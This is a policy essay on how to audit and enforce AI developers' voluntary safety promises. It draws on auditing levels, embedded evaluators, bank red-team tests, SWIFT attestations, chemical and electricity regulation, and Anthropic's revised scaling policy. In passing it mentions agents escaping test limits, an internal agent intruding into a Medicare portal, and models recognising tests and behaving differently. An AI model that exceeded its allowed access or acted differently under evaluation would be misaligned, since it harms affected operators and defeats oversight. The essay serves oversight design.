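Government testers mostly examine models. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, proposed that private auditors should examine the whole company. They warned of four ways in which an auditor can be right about one part of a developer and wrong about the rest:

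- The auditor examines the best-behaved system and misses a riskier one, such as an internal agent.
- The developer changes a filter or adds a tool after the audit, so the findings no longer apply.
- Each component is safe alone, but the system they form is not.
- The public product is secure, but thieves could steal the model from a poorly protected training system.

They defined four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves. The costs are their own very uncertain estimates.

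| Level | What the auditor sees | Example of what it could conclude | What it could miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Several versions of one system, with some safeguards off, and a few internal documents, usually for some weeks | Three weeks of tests found no sign that the system reliably helps with new cyberattacks | Hidden models, abilities that take skill to draw out, and gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–600,000 |
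| AAL-2 | Some of the systems' inner workings, samples of logs, past incidents and staff from several departments, for months | The developer's own tests gave the same results when repeated, and it followed its release rules | Problems in anything the auditor did not sample, and skilled deception | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | All models, relevant staff and major decisions, continuously for years | The developer carried out no large secret training run | Tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
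| AAL-4 | All of this, plus records that reveal tampering, and surprise inspections of hardware | The developer kept to an agreed limit, even if it tried to cheat | Completely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

The researchers recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as the next goal for the leading developers. They thought AAL-2 would be possible by mid-2026, but considered AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 not yet feasible.

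They also say that auditors should choose their own methods and assume the worst if a developer refuses access without a good reason, and that a certificate should lapse when the developer makes an important change. Their independence requirements get stricter at higher levels, and at AAL-3 someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit.

I think AAL-2 is the lowest level that would be of much use to operators. An AAL-1 audit relies heavily on what the developer says about itself, and an auditor who saw only a public product would probably have missed the problems behind the Medicare intrusion. An AAL-2 auditor could have asked how OpenAI reviewed its internal agents' activity, and might have noticed that nobody was checking it promptly. The audit would also cost about a million dollars, which is little compared with the billion or more that the largest developers spend on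 AI.

The levels are a proposal, and nobody has shown that a higher level leads to fewer accidents. Several of the report's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and stand to gain from more auditing. But they were candid about what each level would miss, so the scale is useful to buyers as well as auditors.

### The embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outsiders work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. This is the most direct attempt so far to check a developer's internal controls. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that testing only the finished model could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development.

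Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposed that evaluators check specific safety claims and report publicly on them. A developer might claim, for example, that no agent can reach the internet from a closed test. The evaluators would examine the test system and try to disprove the claim. Such a specific claim is easier to judge than a general statement that a company is safe.

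Anthropic started first, naming Accenture as its first embedded evaluator in September. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, is leading the work. In October, Anthropic began giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that will publish its risk assessments, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). SecureBio is also an evaluator, and Anthropic was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

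On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and the research company Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement fell short of what Sam Altman had promised because it did not give the assessors employee-level access. OpenAI said it was fulfilling its commitment under the September accord, which requires only an external auditor or evaluator.

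The companies and evaluators have also disagreed about what evaluators may publish. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had promised that evaluators could publish key findings "without editorial control". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication (*Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*). By 8 October, Anthropic seemed to have changed its position with some evaluators.

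Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it already knew decided their own conclusions and what to publish, but that it could comment on and approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it did not seek approval of whole reports. It removes confidential information, and the evaluator can say whether OpenAI removed anything major.

Developers have good reason to worry that an evaluator could carry valuable ideas to a rival. One measure under discussion would stop a person embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. That would protect secrets, but if it applied to whole organisations, METR could not work with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and fewer people would be able to compare the two.

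Evaluators also need employees to speak freely. OpenAI dismissed three employees that autumn, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that two of them believed they had lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed their account. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right, but even a mistaken belief could make other staff less willing to talk. A compact could protect anyone who answers an auditor's questions honestly and state in advance which information they may share.

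As of early December, there is too little published work to judge whether embedding finds problems that ordinary tests miss. The first useful evidence would be a report that criticised a developer's controls and led it to change them.

### CBEST: imitating real attackers

The Bank of England launched CBEST in 2014 to find out whether Britain's most important financial firms could withstand a capable attacker. A test takes well over six months:

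1. The firm and its supervisors choose which services to test, such as payments. Only a small group at the firm knows about the test, so its security staff respond as they would to a real attack.
2. A specialist company studies which criminals or foreign governments would be likely to attack the firm, and how.
3. A team of testers imitates those attackers against the firm's live systems, usually for several weeks or months. The small group can stop them if something goes wrong.
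4. The firm agrees with its supervisors on a plan to fix the weaknesses, and they follow its progress.

By 2017 most firms the Bank considered essential to the financial system had completed a test. The Bank does not publish individual results, but its summaries of recent tests describe many of the same weaknesses: poor passwords, staff with more access than they need, unpatched or badly configured systems, weak barriers between networks, and slow detection of intruders. Testers also often succeeded by deceiving employees.

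These are impressive results for a test, because the firms already had large security teams and regular audits, but they are weaker evidence of improvement. If the same weaknesses keep appearing, the firms may be fixing individual faults without changing the habits that cause them. The Bank also tests different firms from year to year, so a trend is hard to see in its summaries.

Other authorities have copied the method. The European Central Bank published a similar framework in 2018, and since 2025 EU law has required the most important financial firms to take such a test at least every three years. Britain's telecoms regulator runs a version called TBEST.

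A power or water company would have to change one part of the method, because a crashed controller could stop a pump, whereas a bank can usually restart a computer that a tester crashes. Testers could attack the live business network, stop at the boundary with the operational technology, and continue on a copy of the controllers in a laboratory. This would show whether an intruder could reach the plant from the office, but it would not prove that the plant itself is secure.

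A CBEST-style test would also be a good way for all three parties in a compact to work together. The authority could supply intelligence about attackers, the operator would open its systems, and the developer could let approved testers use an unreleased model with reduced safeguards. The operator would then learn how well it could defend itself against tools attackers may have in a few months. The testers would need strict supervision, because an agent in a live network could go outside the limits of the test, as agents did in developers' own tests.

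### SWIFT: letting counterparties see

A full CBEST test is far too expensive for thousands of small organisations. SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment instructions, has a cheaper method that covers many more of them.

In February 2016 thieves broke into the computers of Bangladesh's central bank and used its SWIFT connection to request transfers of nearly $1 billion from its account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. They stole $81 million. SWIFT's network was intact, but the New York bank had received apparently genuine instructions from a customer with poor security.

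SWIFT started its Customer Security Programme that year. Each member must state at least once a year whether it meets a list of controls. The 2025 list had 25 compulsory controls and seven recommended ones. For example, a bank must separate its SWIFT computers from its office network. Since 2021, someone independent of the team that runs those computers has had to confirm the statement, though that person can be the bank's own internal auditor.

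A bank can ask to see another bank's statement before doing business with it, which the other bank can refuse. If it refuses or reports a serious gap, the first bank can limit its payments or demand extra checks. SWIFT can also report non-compliant members to their financial supervisors.

SWIFT reported that by the end of 2018, 94 percent of its customers, which sent 99 percent of its traffic, had stated that they met the compulsory controls. The programme was then less than three years old. Participation was high partly because banks could hardly do international business without SWIFT.

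The effect on theft is harder to measure. SWIFT reported in 2019 that thieves had reduced the typical fraudulent payment from $10 million or more to between $250,000 and $2 million. Better controls may have forced them to be more careful, or they may have learned that smaller payments attract less attention. Some thefts continued after the first deadline. A bank could honestly state that it had every control and still have set one up badly, a mistake that a CBEST tester might find.

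Customers have less influence in other sectors. A household can't switch water companies because of an unpatched controller. But an insurer, a lender or a hospital that depends on the water supply could ask to see the water company's statement. Developers could also ask for one before giving an operator access to their strongest models. Developers should not simply turn away operators with weak controls, since those operators often need the most help.

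### When the audited firm pays

Auditors can lose their independence even without a bribe, because an auditor who reports bad news may not get next year's contract. One who also sells consulting to the same client has even more to lose. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen about $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding enormous debts.

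The best evidence I know comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, 2013) found that under the normal system, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it.

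For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate work. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment cannot show which change helped most because the researchers made the changes together.

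Pollution is much easier to measure than a developer's internal controls, so an AI auditor's work would be harder to repeat, but the incentives are similar. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two have run a joint business group since an agreement in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with a developer they assess, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture is large enough not to depend on Anthropic's money, but it still has a valuable partnership to protect.

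Brundage and colleagues recommended public registers of conflicts of interest, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and a ban on auditors selling other services to the same client. They also wanted a body to inspect the auditors, like the one Congress created after Enron, and urged rapid progress on ways to pay auditors without depending on the audited company.

Other industries often treat a client as a threat to independence if it provides more than 10 or 15 percent of an audit firm's fees. This rule would be hard to apply to AI. An auditor that served all five leading developers, charged them equally and had no other clients would get 20 percent of its income from each. It would need more clients, or the limit would have to be higher.

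A central fund, as in Gujarat and in ARI's plan for private verifiers, would address the problem more directly, but it would not be enough alone because evaluators also depend on developers for access. Anthropic has discussed pilots with non-profits that would use their own money, but a developer could still deny access to a non-profit that criticised it. A compact should therefore include the multi-year access agreements that Nguyen and colleagues proposed, and let only a neutral panel end them early.

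### A sample verification clause

A compact could include a clause like this:

> Before releasing a frontier model, the developer will give the authority's testers at least 20 working days with it, including a version with reduced safeguards. The testers will send operators' information-sharing centres a summary they can act on. Each year, an auditor will check how the developer isolates its agents, detects escapes and warns those affected. A neutral panel will choose the auditor and pay it from a common fund. The auditor may examine any model in use, including internal ones, read logs, interview staff in private and run one surprise drill. Twice a year, each operator will state which devices on an agreed list it has repaired, isolated or left exposed, and outside testers will check a random tenth of operators every year. The auditor will publish its conclusions, what it could not examine,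 and how much the developer removed from the report. The developer may remove trade secrets and details that would help an attacker, but may not change the conclusions. Each conclusion will lapse after 12 months, or sooner if the developer makes a major change to the model or controls it covers.

The first part could prove that a model has a dangerous ability but not that it lacks one. Testers might not find a way to draw the ability out, or the model might recognise the test and behave differently. Twenty days would also be too short to match the patience of a foreign intelligence service.

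The second part is roughly an AAL-2 audit. It would probably reveal careless monitoring, but a developer that deliberately hid a model or deleted logs could still deceive the auditor.

The third part would reveal more about operators as a group than about any one operator. Suppose 25 of 500 operators made false statements. Checking 50 operators at random would have about a 93 percent chance of catching at least one of the 25, but would miss 22 or 23 of them on average. An operator that passed could also have undiscovered flaws, or a new connection that an engineer added the following week.

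## What makes a voluntary promise hold

Outside checks can reveal a broken promise, but a company that would lose nothing from exposure may break it anyway. Whether a company keeps a promise depends on what it would gain by breaking it, how likely others are to find out, and what they would do about it.

### A simple condition

The economist Gary Becker analysed crime in these terms in his 1968 essay *Crime and Punishment*. Adapted to a compact, the idea is that a firm keeps its promise when:

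> G ≤ p × (S + V)

*G* is the firm's gain from breaking the promise, and *p* is the chance that someone detects the breach. *S* is the sanction, such as a fine or lost sales, and *V* is the value of the membership the firm would lose.

Suppose a developer could make an extra $20 million by skipping tests it had promised to run. With invented figures for everything else, the developer faces these choices:

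| Arrangement | Chance of detection | Sales lost to bad publicity | Value of membership lost | Expected cost | Does cheating pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publicity only | 2% | $300 million | None | $6 million | Yes |
| Publicity and expulsion | 2% | $300 million | $200 million | $10 million | Yes |
| Publicity and outside audits | 20% | $300 million | None | $60 million | No |
| Publicity, expulsion and outside audits | 20% | $300 million | $200 million | $100 million | No |

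Publicity alone fails in the first row because customers can't punish a breach they never hear about. With a 2 percent chance of detection, bad publicity would have to cost the developer $1 billion to cancel the gain. Improving detection would be easier, since publicity would be enough if auditors caught one breach in 15.

The gain can also change after the developer signs. If a rival's launch raised it to $150 million, cheating would pay even in the last row.

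The condition applies better to deliberate choices than to accidents. OpenAI decided how much to spend on monitoring its agents, but it did not decide to send one into Australia's Medicare portal. Managers may also keep a costly promise because they believe in it.

### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry tried a programme with almost no sanctions. After a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the public came to distrust the whole industry. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association created Responsible Care and made all its members adopt it. The programme's codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but could decide by how much.

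Members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care program assessed their own progress each year, and no outsider had to verify it. When King and Lenox (2000) studied the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, the industry association had never expelled a member for falling short. One board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law limited how far competitors could punish each other.

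King and Lenox used the toxic emissions reports that factories must file with the Environmental Protection Agency, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted emissions of 246 chemicals by toxicity, then compared each facility's total with the amount expected for its size and branch of the industry.

Companies that joined the programme were dirtier than similar companies that did not. From 1990, members also improved more slowly than non-members, by about a ninth of a standard deviation a year. This difference was not statistically significant once the researchers controlled for fixed differences between firms, so they were cautious about saying that the programme did harm. But they found no sign that it helped members improve faster.

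Companies that choose to join a voluntary program may differ from others in ways that emissions data do not show, which can bias comparisons between the two groups. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to remove this bias in a study of 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They looked for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were measuring. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. If New Jersey officials press Dow to clean up a plant there, Dow has more reason to join Responsible Care, but that pressure does not directly change pollution at its Louisiana plant.

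They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the increase equalled roughly four years of lost progress. The estimated increase in pollution relative to output was 15.1 percent. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the earlier draft found increases of 7 to 9 percent on a similar measure, and only in some of its tests. The estimates would also be misleading if companies applied lessons from one plant to another, for example if Dow used what it learned in New Jersey to clean up its operations in Louisiana.

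King and Lenox suggest that joining could make a company worse because membership can act as a "smoke screen" that makes careless companies look careful, so outsiders put less pressure on them.

Responsible Care seems to have done better on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership reduced accidents by 69.3 percent, or about three a year for every 100 plants. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimated reduction was less than a quarter as large. Responsible Care may have done better on accidents because an explosion is hard to hide and damages the company's own plant, so the company gains much less by neglecting precautions.

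The association required outside certification from 2005. This should have raised the chance of detection, but *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019), which studied 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, found no statistically discernible change in emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on the number or severity of accidents at 1,136 facilities. Certification may still have had effects too small for these studies to detect.

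The certificates may have covered the wrong thing. They cover a member's management system at its headquarters and a fraction of its plants, according to *Responsible Care*, a page by SRI Quality System Registrar, which carries out the audits. A factory could have the right procedures and still pollute as much as before. An AI auditor who checked only that a developer had a written plan for escaped agents would have the same problem.

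Expulsion would not have been much of a threat either. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that one company's accident did less harm to other chemical companies after the industry created its new institution. But Jennifer Nash, who studied trade associations' environmental codes, pointed out that companies can enjoy many of an association's collective benefits without joining. A compact should therefore offer members something that outsiders can't get.

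### How electricity rules became mandatory

On 14 August 2003, high-voltage lines in Ohio sagged into overgrown trees and failed. They belonged to FirstEnergy, which also owned the Davis-Besse nuclear plant. The company's alarm software had stopped working, so its control-room staff did not realise how serious the problem was. The failures spread and cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada.

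Utilities founded NERC, the electricity industry's standards body, in 1968 after an earlier blackout. By 2003 its rules required companies to train their operators, warn their neighbours of trouble and quickly return the system to a safe state. American and Canadian investigators found that FirstEnergy had broken several of these rules, but nobody could fine it because the rules were voluntary. The investigators' first recommendation was to make the rules mandatory and enforceable, which NERC itself had been asking Congress to do since the late 1990s.

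Congress provided for mandatory reliability standards for the electric grid in the Energy Policy Act of 2005. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) chose the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) as the enforcement body in 2006, and the first 83 mandatory standards took effect in June 2007. Industry experts still draft the standards and companies vote on them, but FERC must approve them. FERC can also order NERC to write a standard on a subject NERC has neglected. Regional bodies audit the most important grid operators about every three years and most others less often.

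The law allowed penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, and inflation adjustments have since raised the limit to more than $1.5 million. Actual penalties are usually far smaller. Florida Power & Light agreed to pay $25 million after a 2008 blackout. In 2019 NERC fined a company $10 million for 127 violations of security standards. The press identified the company as Duke Energy, and the fine was about 0.04 percent of its yearly revenue. Companies report most violations themselves, partly because doing so reduces the penalty.

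The best comparison between voluntary and mandatory rules comes from protecting power plants against winter weather. After a cold spell caused blackouts in Texas and the Southwest in 2011, FERC and NERC advised power companies to protect their plants against freezing. The advice was voluntary, and many companies did not follow it. In February 2021 plants froze again, more than 4.5 million Texan homes and businesses lost power, and the state counted 246 deaths. NERC's first mandatory cold-weather standards took effect in 2023. Grid operators managed severe cold in January 2024 without cutting off customers, but Texas had introduced its own rules by then, and the weather differed from 2021.

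There is less evidence that the standards have improved cybersecurity. No publicly known cyberattack has cut off customers by disrupting the US high-voltage grid, either before or since 2007.

Critics complain that companies aim only to comply with the standards. The first cybersecurity standards let each company decide which of its assets were critical, and the rules applied only to the computers those assets depended on. In 2009 NERC's security chief, Michael Assante, reported that only 31 percent of surveyed companies had identified even one critical asset. Among companies that owned or ran power stations, the figure was 29 percent. Two years later the Government Accountability Office relayed experts' concern that the rules encouraged a culture of compliance instead of effective security.

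This evidence supports the complaint about how companies behaved, but it is a poor argument for going back to voluntary rules. The companies were using their freedom to define their own duties, and a purely voluntary scheme would have given them more of that freedom. NERC fixed much of the problem in 2016 by introducing common criteria, such as a power station's size, for how strictly to protect a system. A compact should likewise specify which devices and models it covers. The electricity standards still leave out most local distribution lines, so a hospital can lose power because of a weakness that NERC has no authority to inspect.

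### The record on the 2023 commitments

AI companies' earlier promises came with no penalties or audits. In 2023 the Biden White House obtained eight commitments from 15 companies, and Apple joined in 2024. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks and protect model weights, the files needed to copy a model.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turns the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answers them using what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every question separately and agreed 75.6 percent of the time. The whole team settled their disagreements.

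The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent and Anthropic second with 80 percent, while Apple came last with 13 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74 percent and the other ten companies 41 percent. The Forum's members may already have been more careful before they joined, so this difference doesn't mean that joining made them behave better.

Scores also varied a lot between promises:

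- Every company reported what its models could do, which is also good advertising.
- Only OpenAI and Anthropic had an agreement to share non-public information with the government that met the researchers' standard.
- Companies averaged either 17 or 23 percent on protecting model weights, because the paper gives both figures. The difference is apparently due to Palantir, which gets zero in the text and full marks in the results table.

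A company could keep its promise and still score zero, because the researchers counted only public evidence and most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything. For example, a company might protect its model weights well but say nothing about it to avoid helping thieves.

Some scores were also too generous. The average for labelling AI-made sound and images was 92 percent, partly because companies that made no such models passed automatically. The researchers could not tell whether the commitments had changed companies' behaviour. Promises such as "protecting children" were too vague to score with much confidence.

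With so little public evidence, a company could break a promise and expect hardly anyone to notice. Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments state what would count as fulfilling them and require companies to report publicly on their progress. The September 2026 accord does require audits, but it does not require their publication.

### Anthropic's changed pledge

Anthropic itself announced the change to its best-known promise, so detection was not the problem. The promise was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, which linked stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called this a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risks "below acceptable levels". PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to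 pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which required the company to pause training temporarily if its safety measures fell behind.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- It often could not tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but this did not prove that they were dangerous, and slower laboratory studies finished after more powerful models had arrived.
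- The political climate had turned against regulation, so government was doing little to make other companies take similar precautions.
- One company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) also argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer could no longer do useful safety research. The policy acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen.

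Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It will follow the more demanding industry recommendations where it is confident that other relevant developers are following them. It also publishes safety goals and grades its own progress. It issues risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in some cases.

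Critics saw the change as a broken promise. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company was "basically giving up on hard commitments". In a discussion of the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. The post conceded that people could easily have got that impression and that Anthropic was responsible for it.

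Anthropic says it built better filters against chemical and biological misuse to comply with the old policy, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months. But the promise was easiest to keep while the safeguards were manageable. Once keeping it might have meant falling behind rivals, Anthropic could change the policy without asking anyone outside the company. It had published four more versions by July.

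A compact could make such changes harder by requiring several months' notice and the operators' agreement. The argument about competition is also a good reason for developers to make some promises jointly, with each agreeing to hold back a dangerous model if the others do. But each developer would then need evidence that its rivals were complying, which makes outside checks more important.

### What could bind the parties

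A compact has several ways to raise the cost of breaking a promise without putting all its duties into a statute.

| Inducement | Cost of a breach | What it needs | Whom it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Damages, or the loss of a customer | Duties that a court can measure, and someone entitled to sue | Operators outside the contract; developers with no assets that a court can reach |
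| Government purchasing | Loss of public business | Officials willing to change supplier | Developers that do not sell to government, including many foreign ones |
| Insurance | Higher premiums or no cover | Data on losses, access to audits, and a reason to buy cover | Developers rich enough to go without |
| Loss of early access | No advance use of new models | Access worth having, and someone willing to withdraw it | Developers, which supply the access; operators that never had it |
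| Fallback law | Binding duties and penalties | A statute passed in advance, a clear trigger and a regulator ready to act | Foreign developers with no domestic business |

*Contracts* can make a developer owe money for breaking a promise. A developer could agree to pay a water company a fixed sum for each day it delayed telling the company about a stray agent. American courts generally refuse to enforce sums far above a reasonable estimate of the loss, so a contract can't make up for weak detection with enormous damages. Few small utilities could negotiate such terms alone, but an information-sharing centre could draft one agreement for its whole sector. The agreement should let every operator on an agreed list sue, including those that have never bought anything from the developer.

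*Government purchasing* offers a larger reward, and RAND's study of compliance regimes included a model based on it. It can also improve detection, because the False Claims Act rewards employees who expose fraud. They can receive up to 30 percent of what the government recovers from a supplier that knowingly makes a false claim for federal money, and the supplier can owe three times the government's loss. The threat is weak if officials depend on a model they would struggle to replace.

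*Insurance* worked in nuclear power partly because NEIL, the owners' mutual insurer, could use INPO's inspection results to set premiums. AI insurers would need similar access to audits. They would also need customers, but a wealthy developer may prefer to pay for its own accidents unless its contracts require insurance.

*Loss of early access* is a suitable penalty for partners that leak secrets, as when Microsoft expelled a Chinese security firm from its programme. It would be a bad penalty for a utility that was slow to patch, because it would make the utility's customers less safe. The compact could withhold technical details from that utility but keep sending it urgent warnings. Early access also becomes less valuable as open-weight models catch up.

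A *fallback law* would enact duties that take effect only if the compact failed, giving companies a reason to make the compact work. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) note that Japanese and European regulators have used the threat of stricter rules to encourage companies to join voluntary environmental schemes. King and Lenox, following Joseph Rees, describe the American nuclear regulator as INPO's "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

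A fallback law works only while companies believe that officials will use it. Australia tried one with technology companies in 2021, when its parliament passed a law that let the government force Google and Facebook to bargain with news publishers over payment. The government held off applying it while the two companies signed more than 30 voluntary deals. In 2024 Facebook's owner, Meta, announced that it would not renew its deals, and the government still did not use the power.

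An AI version would need a trigger that officials could not easily ignore. The duties could start automatically if a neutral panel found that a major developer had missed a deadline and had not corrected the failure within 60 days. Developers could still bet that Congress would repeal the law first.

These inducements would have little influence on a foreign developer that posts an open-weight model online and sells nothing in the country. The companies that distribute and run such models are easier to influence. A hosting platform or cloud company could promise to carry only models that had passed an agreed test, and risk losing public contracts if it broke the promise. Determined users could still get copies elsewhere.

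Inducements to operators can make attacks harder regardless of which developer's model the attacker uses. For example, an insurer could charge a water company less if it disconnected its controllers from the internet.
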